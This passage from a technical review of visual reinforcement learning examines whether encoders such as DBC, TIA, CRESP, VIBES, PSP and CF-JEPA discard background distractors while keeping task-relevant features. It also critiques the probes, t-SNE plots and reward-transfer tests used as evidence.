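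CRESP multiplies each of the same rewards by a random weight, adds up the results, and trains the encoder and a predictor to output the cosine and sine of the sum. If the next two rewards are 0.5 and 0.8 and the weights are 1 and −2, the sum is −1.1, ignoring discounting, and the targets are about 0.45 and −0.89. The averages of these targets over all possible outcomes, for every choice of weights, form the characteristic function, which determines the whole probability distribution of the rewards. CRESP-T makes the same kind of prediction with a transformer.

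Wang and colleagues attribute CRESP's advantage to learning the full distribution instead of the average. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the simulator is deterministic. A given robot state and sequence of actions can produce only one sequence of rewards, so the distribution contains no more information than the rewards themselves. The many random combinations may simply give the encoder a richer training signal. CRESP's loss doesn't penalise information about the video either, so its encoder may still retain some, although it retains less than the other encoders.

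The way the team split the data may also have raised the probe's scores. They appear to have sampled individual steps instead of whole episodes, so nearly identical frames from one episode could end up in both the training and evaluation data. The probe could then learn to associate a particular movement with the video that accompanied it, and might score better than chance even on an encoder that had removed the video completely. This effect would be larger for encoders that represent the robot in detail, so it is unlikely to explain CRESP's low score for background information, but it could account for some of what the probe found in RSP. Freed and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding neighbours from the same episode.

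### What t-SNE and UMAP pictures can show

Many papers support claims of invariance with a plot of the latent states instead of a probe. t-SNE and UMAP draw each latent state as a dot on a plane, keeping close latent states close together where possible. Zhang and colleagues published a t-SNE plot for DBC, and the CRESP experiments include similar ones. The plot of Reacher Easy movements described above used UMAP.

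In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use t-SNE to argue that their method, T2RD, separates the task from the background. T2RD produces a content vector, which the policy receives, and a style vector for the rest of the image. One loss encourages the content vector to stay the same when the image is blended with an unrelated photograph or its textures are distorted. Another trains the content vector to predict its next value.

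One picture shows ten frames of Cartpole Swingup, each with 40 new backgrounds. The 400 images clustered by the position of the cart and pole, more clearly than with three other methods. A second picture shows 80 versions of a single frame at several points in training. Over time, the content vectors clustered together while the style vectors spread out.

The clusters are evidence that changing the cart and pole moves the latent state further than changing the background does, at least for those ten frames. If the ten states lie at least 10 apart in the latent space and a new background moves a latent state by at most 1, the picture will probably show ten neat clusters, even if each image's exact position within its cluster identifies its background. If the picture contained a thousand states only 0.5 apart, the clusters would overlap, even with the same encoder. How clear the clusters look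 therefore depends partly on which frames the researchers choose.

Distances in the picture can also mislead, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to how crowded the points are in each region. A tight cluster in the picture may be fairly spread out in the latent space, so the gradual tightening in the second picture is hard to interpret without the original distances. A picture is more useful for detecting failure, because dots that group by background are good evidence that the background strongly influences the latent state.

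The background still seems to have had some effect on T2RD's returns. On Cartpole Swingup, the task in the first picture, the average return fell from 847 with the easier test videos to 725 with the harder ones. The harder videos may have changed the content vector or made the cart and pole more difficult to see.

The team also reconstructed images by combining the content vector of an altered frame with the style vector of the original. These images showed the original background, which the team considers strong evidence of separation. But they have the same weakness as the images decoded from denoised MDPs, because the decoder can ignore any trace of the background in the policy's input.

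### Probes for reward and for the robot

Fu and colleagues tested TIA by measuring how well a network could predict reward from the task state s⁺ and from the distractor state s⁻. They used a Gaussian with a variance of 1, so the loss for a perfect prediction is ½ ln(2π), or about 0.92. The loss for s⁺ stayed slightly above this minimum, while the loss for s⁻ was close to that of always guessing the average of past rewards. They conclude that the distractor state is independent of reward.

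The result doesn't show whether the task state s⁺ still contains the background, because the result could be the same even if s⁺ contained the entire street.

The check has limits even as a test for reward. TIA trains the distractor model to make this network worse at predicting reward from s⁻, so a new network trained after the encoder is frozen might do better. The differences in loss can also be small. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, always guessing the average gives a loss of about 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a perfect prediction.

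McInroe, Schäfer and Albrecht (2022), in *Multi-Horizon Representations with Hierarchical Forward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to test what task-relevant information encoders keep. Their method, HKSL, trains several encoders, each to predict its own latent states a different number of steps ahead. They trained the probes to predict the positions of the cart and pole in Cartpole Swingup up to ten steps ahead, and of the ball in Ball in Cup up to three steps ahead. They used ten episodes for training and five others for testing, with and without changes in colour or camera angle.

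HKSL had smaller errors than DrQ, CURL, PI-SAC, DBC and DreamerV2 in nearly every case. Distractors had relatively little effect on its accuracy, although McInroe and colleagues note that it doesn't address them explicitly. A probe can locate the ball whether or not the latent state also records the camera angle, so these results are evidence that the representation is useful but don't show that it leaves out the distractors. The CRESP experiments are more informative about this because they tested the same encoders for both the robot and the background.

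### What does keeping the background cost?

If an encoder keeps the background, it may have less capacity left for the robot. Fu and colleagues tested this by training Dreamer on Cheetah Run with world models of half, normal and double size. With a plain background, size made little difference to returns, so even the smallest model could represent the cheetah well enough. With a video background, returns were much lower but rose with each increase in size. The task requires the same information in both cases, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the background takes up most of the model's capacity.

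But their experiment didn't measure what the latent states contained. A larger network might perform better because it can more easily find a cheetah in front of moving traffic, regardless of how much of the traffic it stores. Dreamer's reconstructions, which showed the street but missed the robot's outline, support Fu and colleagues' explanation.

The results on Realistic ManiSkill are clearer evidence that a model can keep the background and still do the task. The larger DreamerV3 arranged its latent states mostly by room, but its returns were at least as good as those of VIBES. Freed and colleagues describe the two agents as matched because the differences are not significant (p = 0.25 for the cube and p = 0.11 for the faucet), although they note that this doesn't establish that two methods are equivalent. Each agent had only six runs, so DreamerV3 could well be better.

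The smaller DreamerV3, with about a fifteenth as many parameters, did far worse, especially on the faucet task. Encoding the background may have left it too little capacity to represent the robot, but the published neighbour shares cover only the larger model. The comparison also doesn't include a plain background, so the faucet task may simply need a larger network even when there is nothing to ignore.

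VIBES has less than a third as many parameters as the larger DreamerV3, and Freed and colleagues suggest that it needs fewer partly because it doesn't use capacity on backgrounds. But both totals include networks needed only for training, not for choosing actions. VIBES's adversary accounts for 1.9 million of its 3.3 million parameters, and DreamerV3's total includes an image decoder. Without the adversary, VIBES had 1.4 million parameters and scored 509 on the cube and 365 on the faucet. Those scores are better than the small DreamerV3's, but this version of VIBES has twice as many parameters as the small DreamerV3, and the faucet results varied widely between runs.

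The CRESP experiments also suggest that, for the encoders RSP, TDP and RDP, performance depended more on what they kept about the robot than on what they kept about the background video. All three kept nearly the same amount of information about the video, but RSP kept more about the robot. RSP also earned higher returns than the other two on Cartpole Swingup and Cheetah Run at every prediction length tested.

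Keeping the background may hurt performance more when the agent encounters a new one. On Realistic ManiSkill, DreamerV3 trained for about 203,000 steps, or roughly 2,000 episodes of 100 steps, with about 23 episodes in each room. The policy could therefore learn how to act in each room's part of the latent space, and it was evaluated in the same rooms. An unfamiliar room could produce latent states that the policy had never learned to handle. On the Distracting Control Suite, where the test videos were new, DreamerV3 scored far below VIBES. That gap can't be attributed to new backgrounds alone, because the videos moved and the robot's colours and the camera angle also changed.

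## Which distractors get through, and which needed features are lost?

Most of the experiments described so far put a video behind a robot. An encoder that filters out traffic in such a video may still keep a distractor that is easier to predict, looks like the target, or happens to vary with reward. It can also lose a feature the agent needs, such as a target that the agent's actions never move.

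### Scenery that is easy to predict

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, designed a background that a world model can predict perfectly but that is useless for choosing actions. The background is a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured cells. The simulator stores 2,500 such grids and picks one at each step based on the elapsed time (625 possible values) and which of four ranges contains the first number of the agent's previous action.

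A world model has to memorise 640,000 cell colours to reconstruct the grids, but its latent state only has to record which grid is showing. The dynamics model can predict that from the time and the action, so Dreamer's dynamics regulariser hardly penalises encoding the background. Encoding it also lowers the reconstruction error at almost every pixel.

On Cheetah Run, the average returns over three runs were:

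| Agent | Plain background | Driving videos | Predictable grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 |

DrQv2 has no world model, and its encoder learns from value estimates on randomly shifted images. DreamerPro replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with a loss that matches latent states to learned prototypes. PSP (policy-shaped prediction) is the team's own agent.

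With the grids, the four older world-model agents lost about 70% or more of their plain-background return. DreamerV3 redrew the grids very accurately but blurred the cheetah or painted background over it. Unpredictable backgrounds did less harm. DreamerPro's score suggests that dropping image reconstruction is not enough. DrQv2 lost only 23%, which Hutson and colleagues attribute to its encoder learning together with the policy, though the return doesn't show whether the encoder ignored the grids.

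On Hopper Stand, a harder task, none of the 12 runs of the older world-model agents learned a successful policy with the grids in the background, and only one of PSP's three runs did.

PSP keeps Dreamer's decoder but gives more weight in the reconstruction loss to pixels that the policy's output responds to more strongly. Because the measured responses to single pixels are noisy, PSP averages them over each object in the image, using outlines from Segment Anything, a pretrained model that divides images into objects. Suppose the robot covers 5% of the image and the policy responds ten times as strongly to its pixels as to the rest. If the error per pixel is the same everywhere, the robot then accounts for about 32% of the reconstruction loss instead of 5%.

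PSP can use a policy to identify only the features that the policy already uses, and an untrained policy responds to pixels more or less at random. PSP therefore spreads a tenth of the weight evenly over the image.

Predictable motion is also a problem for joint-embedding world models. These models learn to predict their own next latent state from recorded images and actions, usually without any reward. To act, they search for a series of actions whose predicted latent state is close to that of a goal image. LeWM, a recent example, prevents collapse by adding a loss term that spreads out the latent states.

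In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image at constant speed and never cover the task. When they trained LeWM with the rectangles present, its success rate on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, was 1%, compared with a published 96% without them. On a reaching task, it was 7% instead of 86%.

Latent prediction favours distractors like the rectangles because they are easy to predict within an episode and differ between episodes. On the reaching task, LeWM's latent states varied along roughly 48 directions without the rectangles but only about two with them. Two directions could encode the positions of two rectangles, but Byrd and colleagues did not test whether they did. With the rectangles added, a decoder trained on the frozen latent states could no longer draw the arm.

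### Objects that look like the target

Dreamer mistook a yellow distractor for the blue target in the block environment that Fu and colleagues built, where the objects differed only in colour and role. A street, by contrast, differs from a cheetah in shape, texture and motion.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, tested joint-embedding models for this kind of confusion on three tasks: moving through two rooms, Push-T, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into the scene. In Push-T, up to eight extra T-shaped blocks move as if someone were pushing them, while the real block, the actions and the goal stay the same.

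When the models trained and planned with eight distractors, the existing methods kept on average 42% of the success rate they had without any. This overstates their performance, because a random policy already succeeds 29.1% of the time. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time without distractors would fall to 34%, barely above chance. Training on cluttered scenes therefore did not teach these models which object mattered. Linear probes' predictions of the task's physical quantities, such as positions, also became less accurate. Their correlation with the true values fell by about 0.5 on average, so the clutter had displaced information that the agent needed.

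The team's own model, ConfigWM, kept 83.8%. It receives a sentence naming the relevant object, and its encoder trains on pairs of cluttered and clean images, learning to match the clean version. When the researchers substituted a sentence naming a different object, success in cluttered scenes fell from 67.8% to 31.6%. The encoder can evidently suppress look-alikes, but it relies on far more explicit supervision than reward provides.

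An agent could in principle use reward to identify the right block, because only that block's position affects the reward. TIA's results with look-alike blocks give some support for this, although its return fell when there were more distractors than in training.

### Moving cameras and misleading cues

In the denoised MDP experiments, adding a drifting camera to a video background cut most agents' returns by more than half. The camera's position may have stayed in the latent state and disrupted the policy, or the robot's pose may have become harder to infer. Returns alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the VIBES comparison does not score camera movement separately.

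An agent can also score well with a moving camera because it barely uses the camera. Byrd and colleagues found that success on their cube task did not change even when they turned the camera so far that the robot was out of view. The agent commands gripper positions directly, so once it has encoded the goal image, it does not need to see where the arm is.

Reward prediction can also make an encoder keep distractors that merely correlate with reward. Suppose the background is bright on 80% of the steps that earn reward 1 and on 20% of those that earn 0, with both rewards equally common. Early in training, the encoder encodes the robot's pose so poorly that the encoded pose predicts the reward correctly only 60% of the time. A reward model that uses the brightness then has an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for one that uses the pose, so training favors encoding the brightness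 first. Once the encoder captures the pose accurately, the brightness no longer improves the prediction, but the reward loss does not remove it.

The Distracting Control Suite chooses its videos independently of reward, so it cannot test distractors that correlate with reward. The faulty sensor in the denoised MDP experiments comes closer, but the video there changed the reward, so it was not strictly a distractor. The predictable grids may correlate with reward by accident. A cheetah needs time to build up speed at the start of an episode, so elapsed time helps to predict reward, and the grid shows how much time has elapsed. Some of the damage from the grids may therefore come from reward prediction as well as reconstruction.

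### New kinds of background

An encoder may learn to ignore the distractors it trains with but still respond to unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues trained DBC against a background of drifting circles, and its performance carried over to backgrounds of Kinetics videos. Fu and colleagues found that TIA transferred easily from one set of videos to another but did badly with videos after training on random noise.

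The difference may come more from the training backgrounds than from the methods. Drifting circles have edges and move as whole objects, as cars do. Random noise has no edges or whole objects, so TIA's distractor model never learns to draw shapes, and its task model never has to distinguish the robot from another moving object. Fu and colleagues recommend more varied training data and point out that TIA cannot revise what counts as relevant once training ends.

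In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) measured how much varied training data help. They tested DINO-WM, a joint-embedding world model that reads images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder. The model had to steer a point through a maze. With four altered backgrounds and with moving dots, its success rate fell by an average of 21.5% across these five changes, compared with the usual background. After they retrained it with randomly altered backgrounds in 40% of the data, the average drop was 7.8%, but it was still 22% under a strong colour gradient outside the range of the training backgrounds.

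The new method trains a small extra encoder on top of DINOv2 with a loss similar to DBC's but without the reward term. It lost nothing on average in the maze. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, a large change of colour cut DINO-WM's success rate from 0.48 to about 0.14, while the new method's fell from 0.36 to about 0.32. The extra encoder therefore protected the agent from new backgrounds, but it also seems to have discarded some useful information, since its success rate was lower than DINO-WM's when nothing had changed. Each maze success rate comes from 50 attempts, so differences of a few percentage points there mean little.

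Much of this robustness seems to come from the pretrained features. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch with the same loss, the large colour change cut success in the maze by 62%. The loss could remove the background from features that already described the scene well, but it did not produce such features from the maze recordings alone.

### Needed features that the agent cannot move

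The target in Reacher Easy determines the reward, but the agent's actions never move it. Freed and colleagues suspect that this is why so many agents do badly on the task.

Their results fit this explanation but do not establish it. VIBES scored about 930 with or without its adversary, so predicting reward and the next latent state is enough to preserve the target. But DreamerV3, which is not designed to favor things the agent moves, scored only 332, perhaps because the target is so small. Enlarging the target or probing each agent's latent state for the target's position would help to separate the two explanations.

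Inverse models, which train an encoder by inferring the agent's action from consecutive images, can omit features the task requires. In Reacher, the agent has to reach a target, but the target's position is no more useful for inferring the action than a drifting cloud in the background, so the training objective doesn't require the encoder to represent it.

One-step inverse models can also lose features that the agent controls. Suppose a walker starts at position 0 in the middle of a long corridor and moves one position left or right at each step. An encoder that records only the remainder when the position is divided by 3 can still identify every step, because a right step raises the remainder by 1 and a left step lowers it by 1 (counting in a circle). But it can't distinguish position 3 from position −3, which are on opposite sides of the start. Fu and colleagues describe a similar problem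 with an arm that pushes an object. The encoder can leave out the object because the arm alone is enough to identify the action.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, address this by inferring a whole series of actions. In their example, someone walks along a path beside a pond, with ducks and people moving in view. The full state has two parts, s for the walker's position and ξ for everything else, and the two evolve separately:

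T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

Here a is the action and a prime marks the next step. The part ξ may be arbitrarily complicated and may follow a pattern over time, but it must not affect the task. Each image must also contain enough information to identify both parts.

Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, builds up a list of action sequences, or paths. In the corridor, it works as follows:

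1. After two steps there are four possible paths: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.
2. The algorithm follows randomly chosen paths and trains a classifier to tell from the final image which path produced it.
3. Left-right and right-left both end at the start, so the classifier cannot tell them apart, and the algorithm deletes one of them.
4. It extends each of the three remaining paths by one more step in either direction and repeats the procedure.

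Three steps to the right end at 3, and three steps to the left end at −3. The classifier has to distinguish these positions because different paths lead to them. The ducks don't help it, because the algorithm chooses paths without regard to them. The trained classifier therefore also works as an encoder that assigns each image to a position and ignores the pond.

Efroni and colleagues prove that the number of samples this takes grows in proportion to

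(S·A)² · H · log(|F| / δ)

where S is the number of states the agent can control, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of classifiers under consideration and δ the allowed probability of failure. Doubling the number of positions quadruples the data, but a million possible arrangements of ducks do not appear in the formula at all. A more complicated scene may still call for a larger set of classifiers, which enters only through the logarithm. The guarantee needs nearly deterministic movement. With 20 positions and 25 steps, the algorithm tolerates a level of randomness of at most 1/(4·S·H), or 1 in 2,000. That is a strict condition for a physical robot.

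In a 2022 paper, Lamb and colleagues also use multi-step inverse models, aiming for an algorithm that is guaranteed to discover the part of the state an agent controls. According to Hutson and colleagues, the algorithm discards information about everything else.

Both algorithms would drop the target in Reacher. The target evolves independently of the arm, so it belongs in ξ. But it also determines the reward, which breaks the assumption that ξ does not affect the task. The agent would learn how to reach every pose of the arm, but its representation would not include which pose earns reward. Using more steps would not help, because no series of actions changes the target. Keeping the target in the representation would require a reward loss.

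The joint-embedding model of Byrd and colleagues, CF-JEPA, makes the same kind of split with neural networks. The larger part of its latent state, 128 numbers, receives the actions, and a small network has to infer the action from two consecutive values of it. The remaining 64 numbers receive no actions, and training penalises them if another network can infer the action from them. The planner uses only the first part. SMWM, a rival model, applies the action-inference loss to its whole latent state and has no separate part for distractors. With the sliding rectangles, the success rates were:

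| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Push-T | 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Two rooms | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Two rooms | 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Inferring actions makes a large difference on Push-T and in the two rooms, while the separate part matters mainly with many rectangles or a thin robot arm. On Reacher, the goal comes as a separate image, so the planner can get the arm's desired pose from it and never needs the target's position in the current image. CF-JEPA's success on Reacher therefore does not show that it has solved the problem of the target.

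Byrd and colleagues also trained a decoder on each part of CF-JEPA's latent state. The decoder for the controllable part produced a clear image of the arm, while the other produced only a blur. Because the test images had no distractor rectangles, these results show that the controllable part kept the arm, but not whether it dropped the distractors.

On Push-T, CF-JEPA did better with rectangles (0.87) than without them (0.78). Byrd and colleagues suggest that the term that spreads out the latent states forces both parts to hold something, so when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, some information about the block ends up in the part the planner doesn't use. In support of this, probes predicted the block's position and angle from the controllable part more accurately after training with rectangles.

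### What sparse reward leaves unmarked

An agent can't use reward to learn which features are relevant until it has received some. Efroni and colleagues point out that until then, bisimulation merges all states into one, the same collapse described earlier for DBC, which gives the agent no help in exploring. Fu and colleagues suspect that very sparse reward would also hurt TIA, but they did not test this.

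Predictive Path Elimination avoids the problem by exploring without reward. It searches for a set of paths that reach every state the agent can control. The agent can later use these paths for any reward that depends on those states.

Toso and colleagues deliberately remove reward from the bisimulation loss, which creates the same situation. The target distance between two states is then the discounted distance between their predicted next states. If the latent space is bounded and the predictions are accurate, this can hold for every pair of states only if all the distances are 0. A further loss term therefore has to prevent collapse by making the latent states vary, mostly in directions other than the one along which the pretrained features vary most. That direction is assumed to reflect mainly the background. Because the bisimulation loss alone does not separate useful features from useless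 ones, what this encoder keeps depends on the prediction loss and on this assumption about the background.

### Scenery that the agent can alter

Distractors in the standard benchmarks are easier to identify because the agent cannot affect them. A robot in the Distracting Control Suite cannot change the video behind it, and a robot arm in Realistic ManiSkill cannot change the room. Fu and colleagues switched off collisions between blocks, Shen and colleagues pasted in objects that follow recorded paths, and the moving dots in the maze pass by without touching the agent.

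An encoder can therefore pass these tests without learning what matters for reward, if it keeps whatever responds to the agent, along with the occasional target, and drops the rest. A better test would include things that the agent constantly changes but that don't affect reward, such as its shadow or footprints in sand.

The grids of Hutson and colleagues are the main evidence of this kind, because the choice of grid depends partly on the agent's previous action. The grid reveals which of four ranges the first number of that action fell into, so training an encoder to infer actions, as inverse models do, encourages it to keep the grid instead of discarding it. Denoised MDPs have a similar problem. In their two-part form, anything that depends on the agent's actions tends to stay in the part that the policy uses.

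PSP does the opposite of an inverse model. It trains a small network to predict the previous action from the encoded image, and trains the encoder to make that prediction harder. The world model already receives the action as a separate input, so the image encoder can omit the action without depriving the world model of information. Adding only this adversary to DreamerV3 raised its return with the grids from 158 to 324. Adding only the policy-based pixel weights, without dividing the image into objects, raised the return with the grids to 379 but lowered the return on a plain background from 521 to 418. The complete method reached 383 with the grids and 712 without them.

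This evidence is thin because it covers only two tasks with three runs each, and most runs of every world-model agent failed on the harder task. The grids also vary with both time and the action. Comparing them with unpredictable backgrounds shows that predictability matters, but isolating the effect of the agent's influence would require a comparison with grids that depend only on time.

The agent's effect on the grids also lasts only one step, whereas a block that a robot knocks aside stays where it lands and may get in the way later. RoboDesk has loose blocks like this, but the published results do not measure how much each encoder records about them. It is also impossible to tell from the returns with the grids what PSP's encoder dropped. PSP spreads a tenth of its reconstruction weight evenly over the image, so recording which grid is showing still reduces its reconstruction loss.

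## What happens to a filtered representation when the reward changes?

Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the reward. The street behind the cheetah is irrelevant to running, but it would matter if the agent earned reward for stopping whenever a car passed. An encoder that had filtered out the street would then lack information the agent needs. Changing the reward can therefore also test what an encoder has discarded.

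### From walking to running

Zhang and colleagues prove that if an encoder's latent distances exactly match the bisimulation metric, its latent state contains information about every causal ancestor of the reward, meaning every feature that affects reward now or later. They conclude that the encoder will also work for a new reward if all of the new reward's causal ancestors are also causal ancestors of the old one.

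By this theorem, an encoder trained on walking should carry over to running, because both rewards depend on forward speed and whatever contributes to it. It should not carry over to picking up objects, because objects are unlikely to affect the reward for walking.

The proof changes one feature at a time. Changing a feature that is not an ancestor of the reward leaves the distance at 0, as with any distractor. Changing an ancestor can make the distance positive, but not necessarily in every state.

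In the earlier room with a door, for example, the shade was an ancestor of reward, but bisimulation merged light and dark once the robot was at the right. Suppose a new task gives a reward of 1 for "stay" in the light and for "go right" in the dark, and 0 otherwise. The shade is the only feature that affects the new reward, so the theorem's condition holds. Yet a robot at the right that uses the old encoder can't tell light from dark. If both are equally common, it receives an average reward of 0.5 per step, half the maximum.

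The metric also scales each feature by its effect on the old reward. A feature that affects this reward a hundredth as much as speed does may move the latent state only about a hundredth as far, so small training errors could obscure it even when a policy needs it.

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained DBC on a simulated walking task with circles drifting in the background. They then froze the encoder and used SAC to train new policies for standing and running, with ten seeds. They report that the frozen encoder was sufficient for both tasks, but they published only learning curves.

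This experiment covers only the favourable case, in which the walker's body is the same in all three tasks, the rewards concern its posture and movement, and the circles never affect the reward. A harder test would reward the walker for stopping when a red circle passes overhead. The drop in return with a frozen encoder would then indicate how much information about the circles the encoder had lost. The drop might be smaller than the theorem suggests, because the circles move predictably and DBC removes predictable scenery slowly.

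### When a coordinate stops mattering

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, come closer to the unfavourable case. They trained DBC's encoder in a two-dimensional maze, where it received the agent's coordinates x and y and five random numbers. One reward was the negative distance to the point (10, 10), which depends on both coordinates, and the other was the negative distance to a target value of x, which depends only on x. They measured how much the latent state varied with each input.

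When the reward depended only on x, the encoder became much less sensitive to y. An agent that reused this encoder to reach (10, 10) might not be able to tell whether the goal was above or below it. However, the experiment did not measure the loss in return or how long retraining would take. A new policy might still recover y from a faint trace in the representation, much as a probe can recover a faint background. It is also unclear how much information about y the encoder should have dropped, because y still affects future reward if walls block some routes to the target x.

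In the same experiments, the encoder also kept information that was irrelevant under either reward. It mostly ignored the random numbers when they changed independently at every step. When they were correlated over time, both the encoder and its latent dynamics model became much more sensitive to them. This fits the earlier calculation that DBC removes predictable distractors slowly. DBC can therefore lose a coordinate needed for a later task while keeping noise that never affects reward.

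Toso and colleagues found that reward had much less influence on their bisimulation encoder. For a navigation task, they added a reward predictor to one version and concluded from the training losses that it added almost nothing to what the encoder learned from the dynamics. Unlike DBC's, their encoder also has a loss term that keeps latent states varied, so how much an encoder forgets may depend on the other losses used to train it.

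*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experimental design that could measure how much forgetting hurts performance. An agent first learns to reach one goal with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. The experimenters then freeze its representation, attach a new value network, and give the agent 100,000 steps to learn a different goal. Because the value network is new, any advantage over learning from scratch comes from the representation. The experimenters also rank the new goals by their similarity to the old one. If some of the new rewards depended on former distractors, the same procedure could measure how much return a filtered encoder loses. Unfreezing the encoder would then show how quickly it recovers.

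Freed and colleagues state that VIBES has to relearn its representation when the reward changes, but they did not test this. VIBES trained for 500,000 steps on each task in the Distracting Control Suite, so learning ten tasks from scratch would take 5 million steps. Reusing recorded data could reduce that total. For example, DBC stores past steps with their original images, which still contain everything the encoder discarded. If someone can label those images with the new reward, the encoder can start relearning before the agent takes another step.

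### No filter suits every reward

Training on many goals is another way to prepare a representation for new rewards. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a representation trained this way can be sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. With a finite number of states, such a reward is a list of numbers, one for each state. Any such list is a weighted sum of rewards that are each nonzero in only one state.

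An encoder that serves every possible reward can't merge any of the room's four states. For example, if the reward is 1 at (right, light) and 0 everywhere else, an encoder that merges (right, light) with (right, dark) can't represent it. Every other pair of states can also be separated by some reward. Likewise, an encoder can safely discard the street only if no future reward will depend on it.

Methods that filter images without using a reward still make an assumption about future rewards. Action-bisimulation and empowerment both assume that these rewards will depend on what the agent can control and whatever affects that control.

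### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, replace the reward difference in the bisimulation metric with a difference in what the agent can control in one step:

d(s, s′) = (1 − c) · ‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖₁ + c · E[ W( P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a); d ) ]

Here ψ is a small encoder that learns to infer the action from two consecutive images, with a penalty that discourages it from keeping anything else. The average E is over random actions, so the metric doesn't depend on a policy. The main encoder then learns latent distances that match d, as in DBC.

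The second term extends control beyond a single step. Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions, and an obstacle changes ψ by 1 only when it is right next to the robot. With c = 0.9, the first round gives a distance of 0.1 between a state with an adjacent obstacle and the same state without it. If the obstacle is one cell further away, only one of the four actions brings the robot next to it, so the second round gives a distance of 0.9 × ¼ × 0.1 = 0.0225. An obstacle's influence therefore spreads outwards but fades quickly with distance.

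In one test of action-bisimulation, the agent was confined to a corridor but could see obstacles outside it. Adding or removing obstacles inside the corridor changed the latent state, but changing those outside did not. An encoder trained on the reward for reaching a particular goal could also drop obstacles that the agent can reach but that don't affect that goal. Action-bisimulation keeps these obstacles, which may matter for a later goal.

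Rudolph and colleagues pretrained encoders on data from random actions, then trained navigation policies in a grid, a point maze and Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. Over five seeds per environment, agents learned faster with action-bisimulation than with the other pretraining methods. This advantage was larger when the point maze had video backgrounds.

Action-bisimulation's final scores, however, were close to those of an encoder that only inferred single actions. In the point maze, action-bisimulation scored −30.8, the single-step encoder −29.7, and learning from scratch −128.4. In Habitat, the scores were 0.775, 0.772 and 0.728, in the same order. Most of the final benefit in the point maze therefore seems to come from inferring actions, while the extension to later steps mainly speeds up learning.

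The encoders kept learning during task training, so these results show that action-bisimulation gives a good starting point, but not that its pretrained latent state is sufficient. Rudolph and colleagues point out that this state leaves out goals the agent can't move, so task training has to add them. It can also miss things the agent controls. For example, if a small display in the corner of the image showed the last action, ψ could infer the action from the display and ignore the robot.

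### Empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues learn representations from empowerment, the largest mutual information an agent can achieve between the skill it chooses and the state it later reaches. A skill is one of a set of policies. If each of four skills reliably leads to a different corner of a room, empowerment is ln 4, or about 1.39. If two of them lead to the same corner, empowerment falls to ln 3, or about 1.10. The agent therefore learns skills whose outcomes are easy to tell apart.

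A network is trained to infer the skill from the starting state and a later state. The street doesn't help, because no skill affects it. The network uses separate encoders for the two states, and they group states differently. Suppose an agent arrives at a door that is open half the time and locked otherwise. It gets there the same way in both cases, so the encoder for later states merges them. The encoder for starting states separates them, because an open door gives the agent more options.

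The theory also covers features the agent can't control but that affect those it can, such as wind on a sailing boat. If movement is deterministic and any two states can be reached in the same number of steps from some common starting point, the encoder for later states keeps both kinds of feature. It would then be sufficient for any reward that depends only on those features. Without these conditions, even the two encoders together can miss something relevant.

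Bastankhah and colleagues tested the method on a point maze, a four-legged robot and an image-based simulated kitchen. They added time-correlated noise to the inputs in each. The latent states varied at least about 1,000 times as much with the relevant inputs as with the noise. In the maze, linear probes recovered the x and y coordinates almost perfectly. Policies trained on the frozen representations earned much higher returns than policies trained on the raw noisy inputs.

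Because the encoder is frozen, this tests what pretraining kept more directly than the action-bisimulation experiments do. But a variance ratio of 1,000 is a distance ratio of only about 32, so a probe might still recover the noise. The return comparison also doesn't include a frozen bisimulation encoder, so it can't show which of the two encoders transfers better to a new reward.

Like inverse models, this approach can omit the target in Reacher. A reward-trained encoder can keep the target but may lose a coordinate that the current reward doesn't use.

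How the agent collects data also affects what these methods discard. Bastankhah and colleagues trained a multi-step inverse model on recordings from policies that reacted to noise to different degrees. When the actions were 95% independent of the noise, the encoder largely ignored it. At 60% and 20%, it encoded more and more of the noise, because the noise helped predict the actions. Random actions avoid this problem but may rarely take the agent to distant parts of a large environment.

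### Keeping more in a larger model

Large world models can be trained before a task determines which information is relevant. Freed and colleagues contrast VIBES with DreamerV4, a later version of Dreamer that learns from unlabelled video before it is given a particular task. DreamerV4's representation is not tied to one reward, but learning it requires a much larger model and dataset. They left DreamerV4 out of their comparison because it addresses a different problem, learning many tasks from recorded human demonstrations.

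The larger DreamerV3 shows the trade-off on a small scale. It grouped its latent states mostly by room, which wasted capacity when the task was lifting a cube. If the next task required different behavior in each room, DreamerV3's encoder would already have most of the information needed, while VIBES would have only traces of it. That information is of little use to a small robot that does one job, but more useful to a robot whose next job is unknown.

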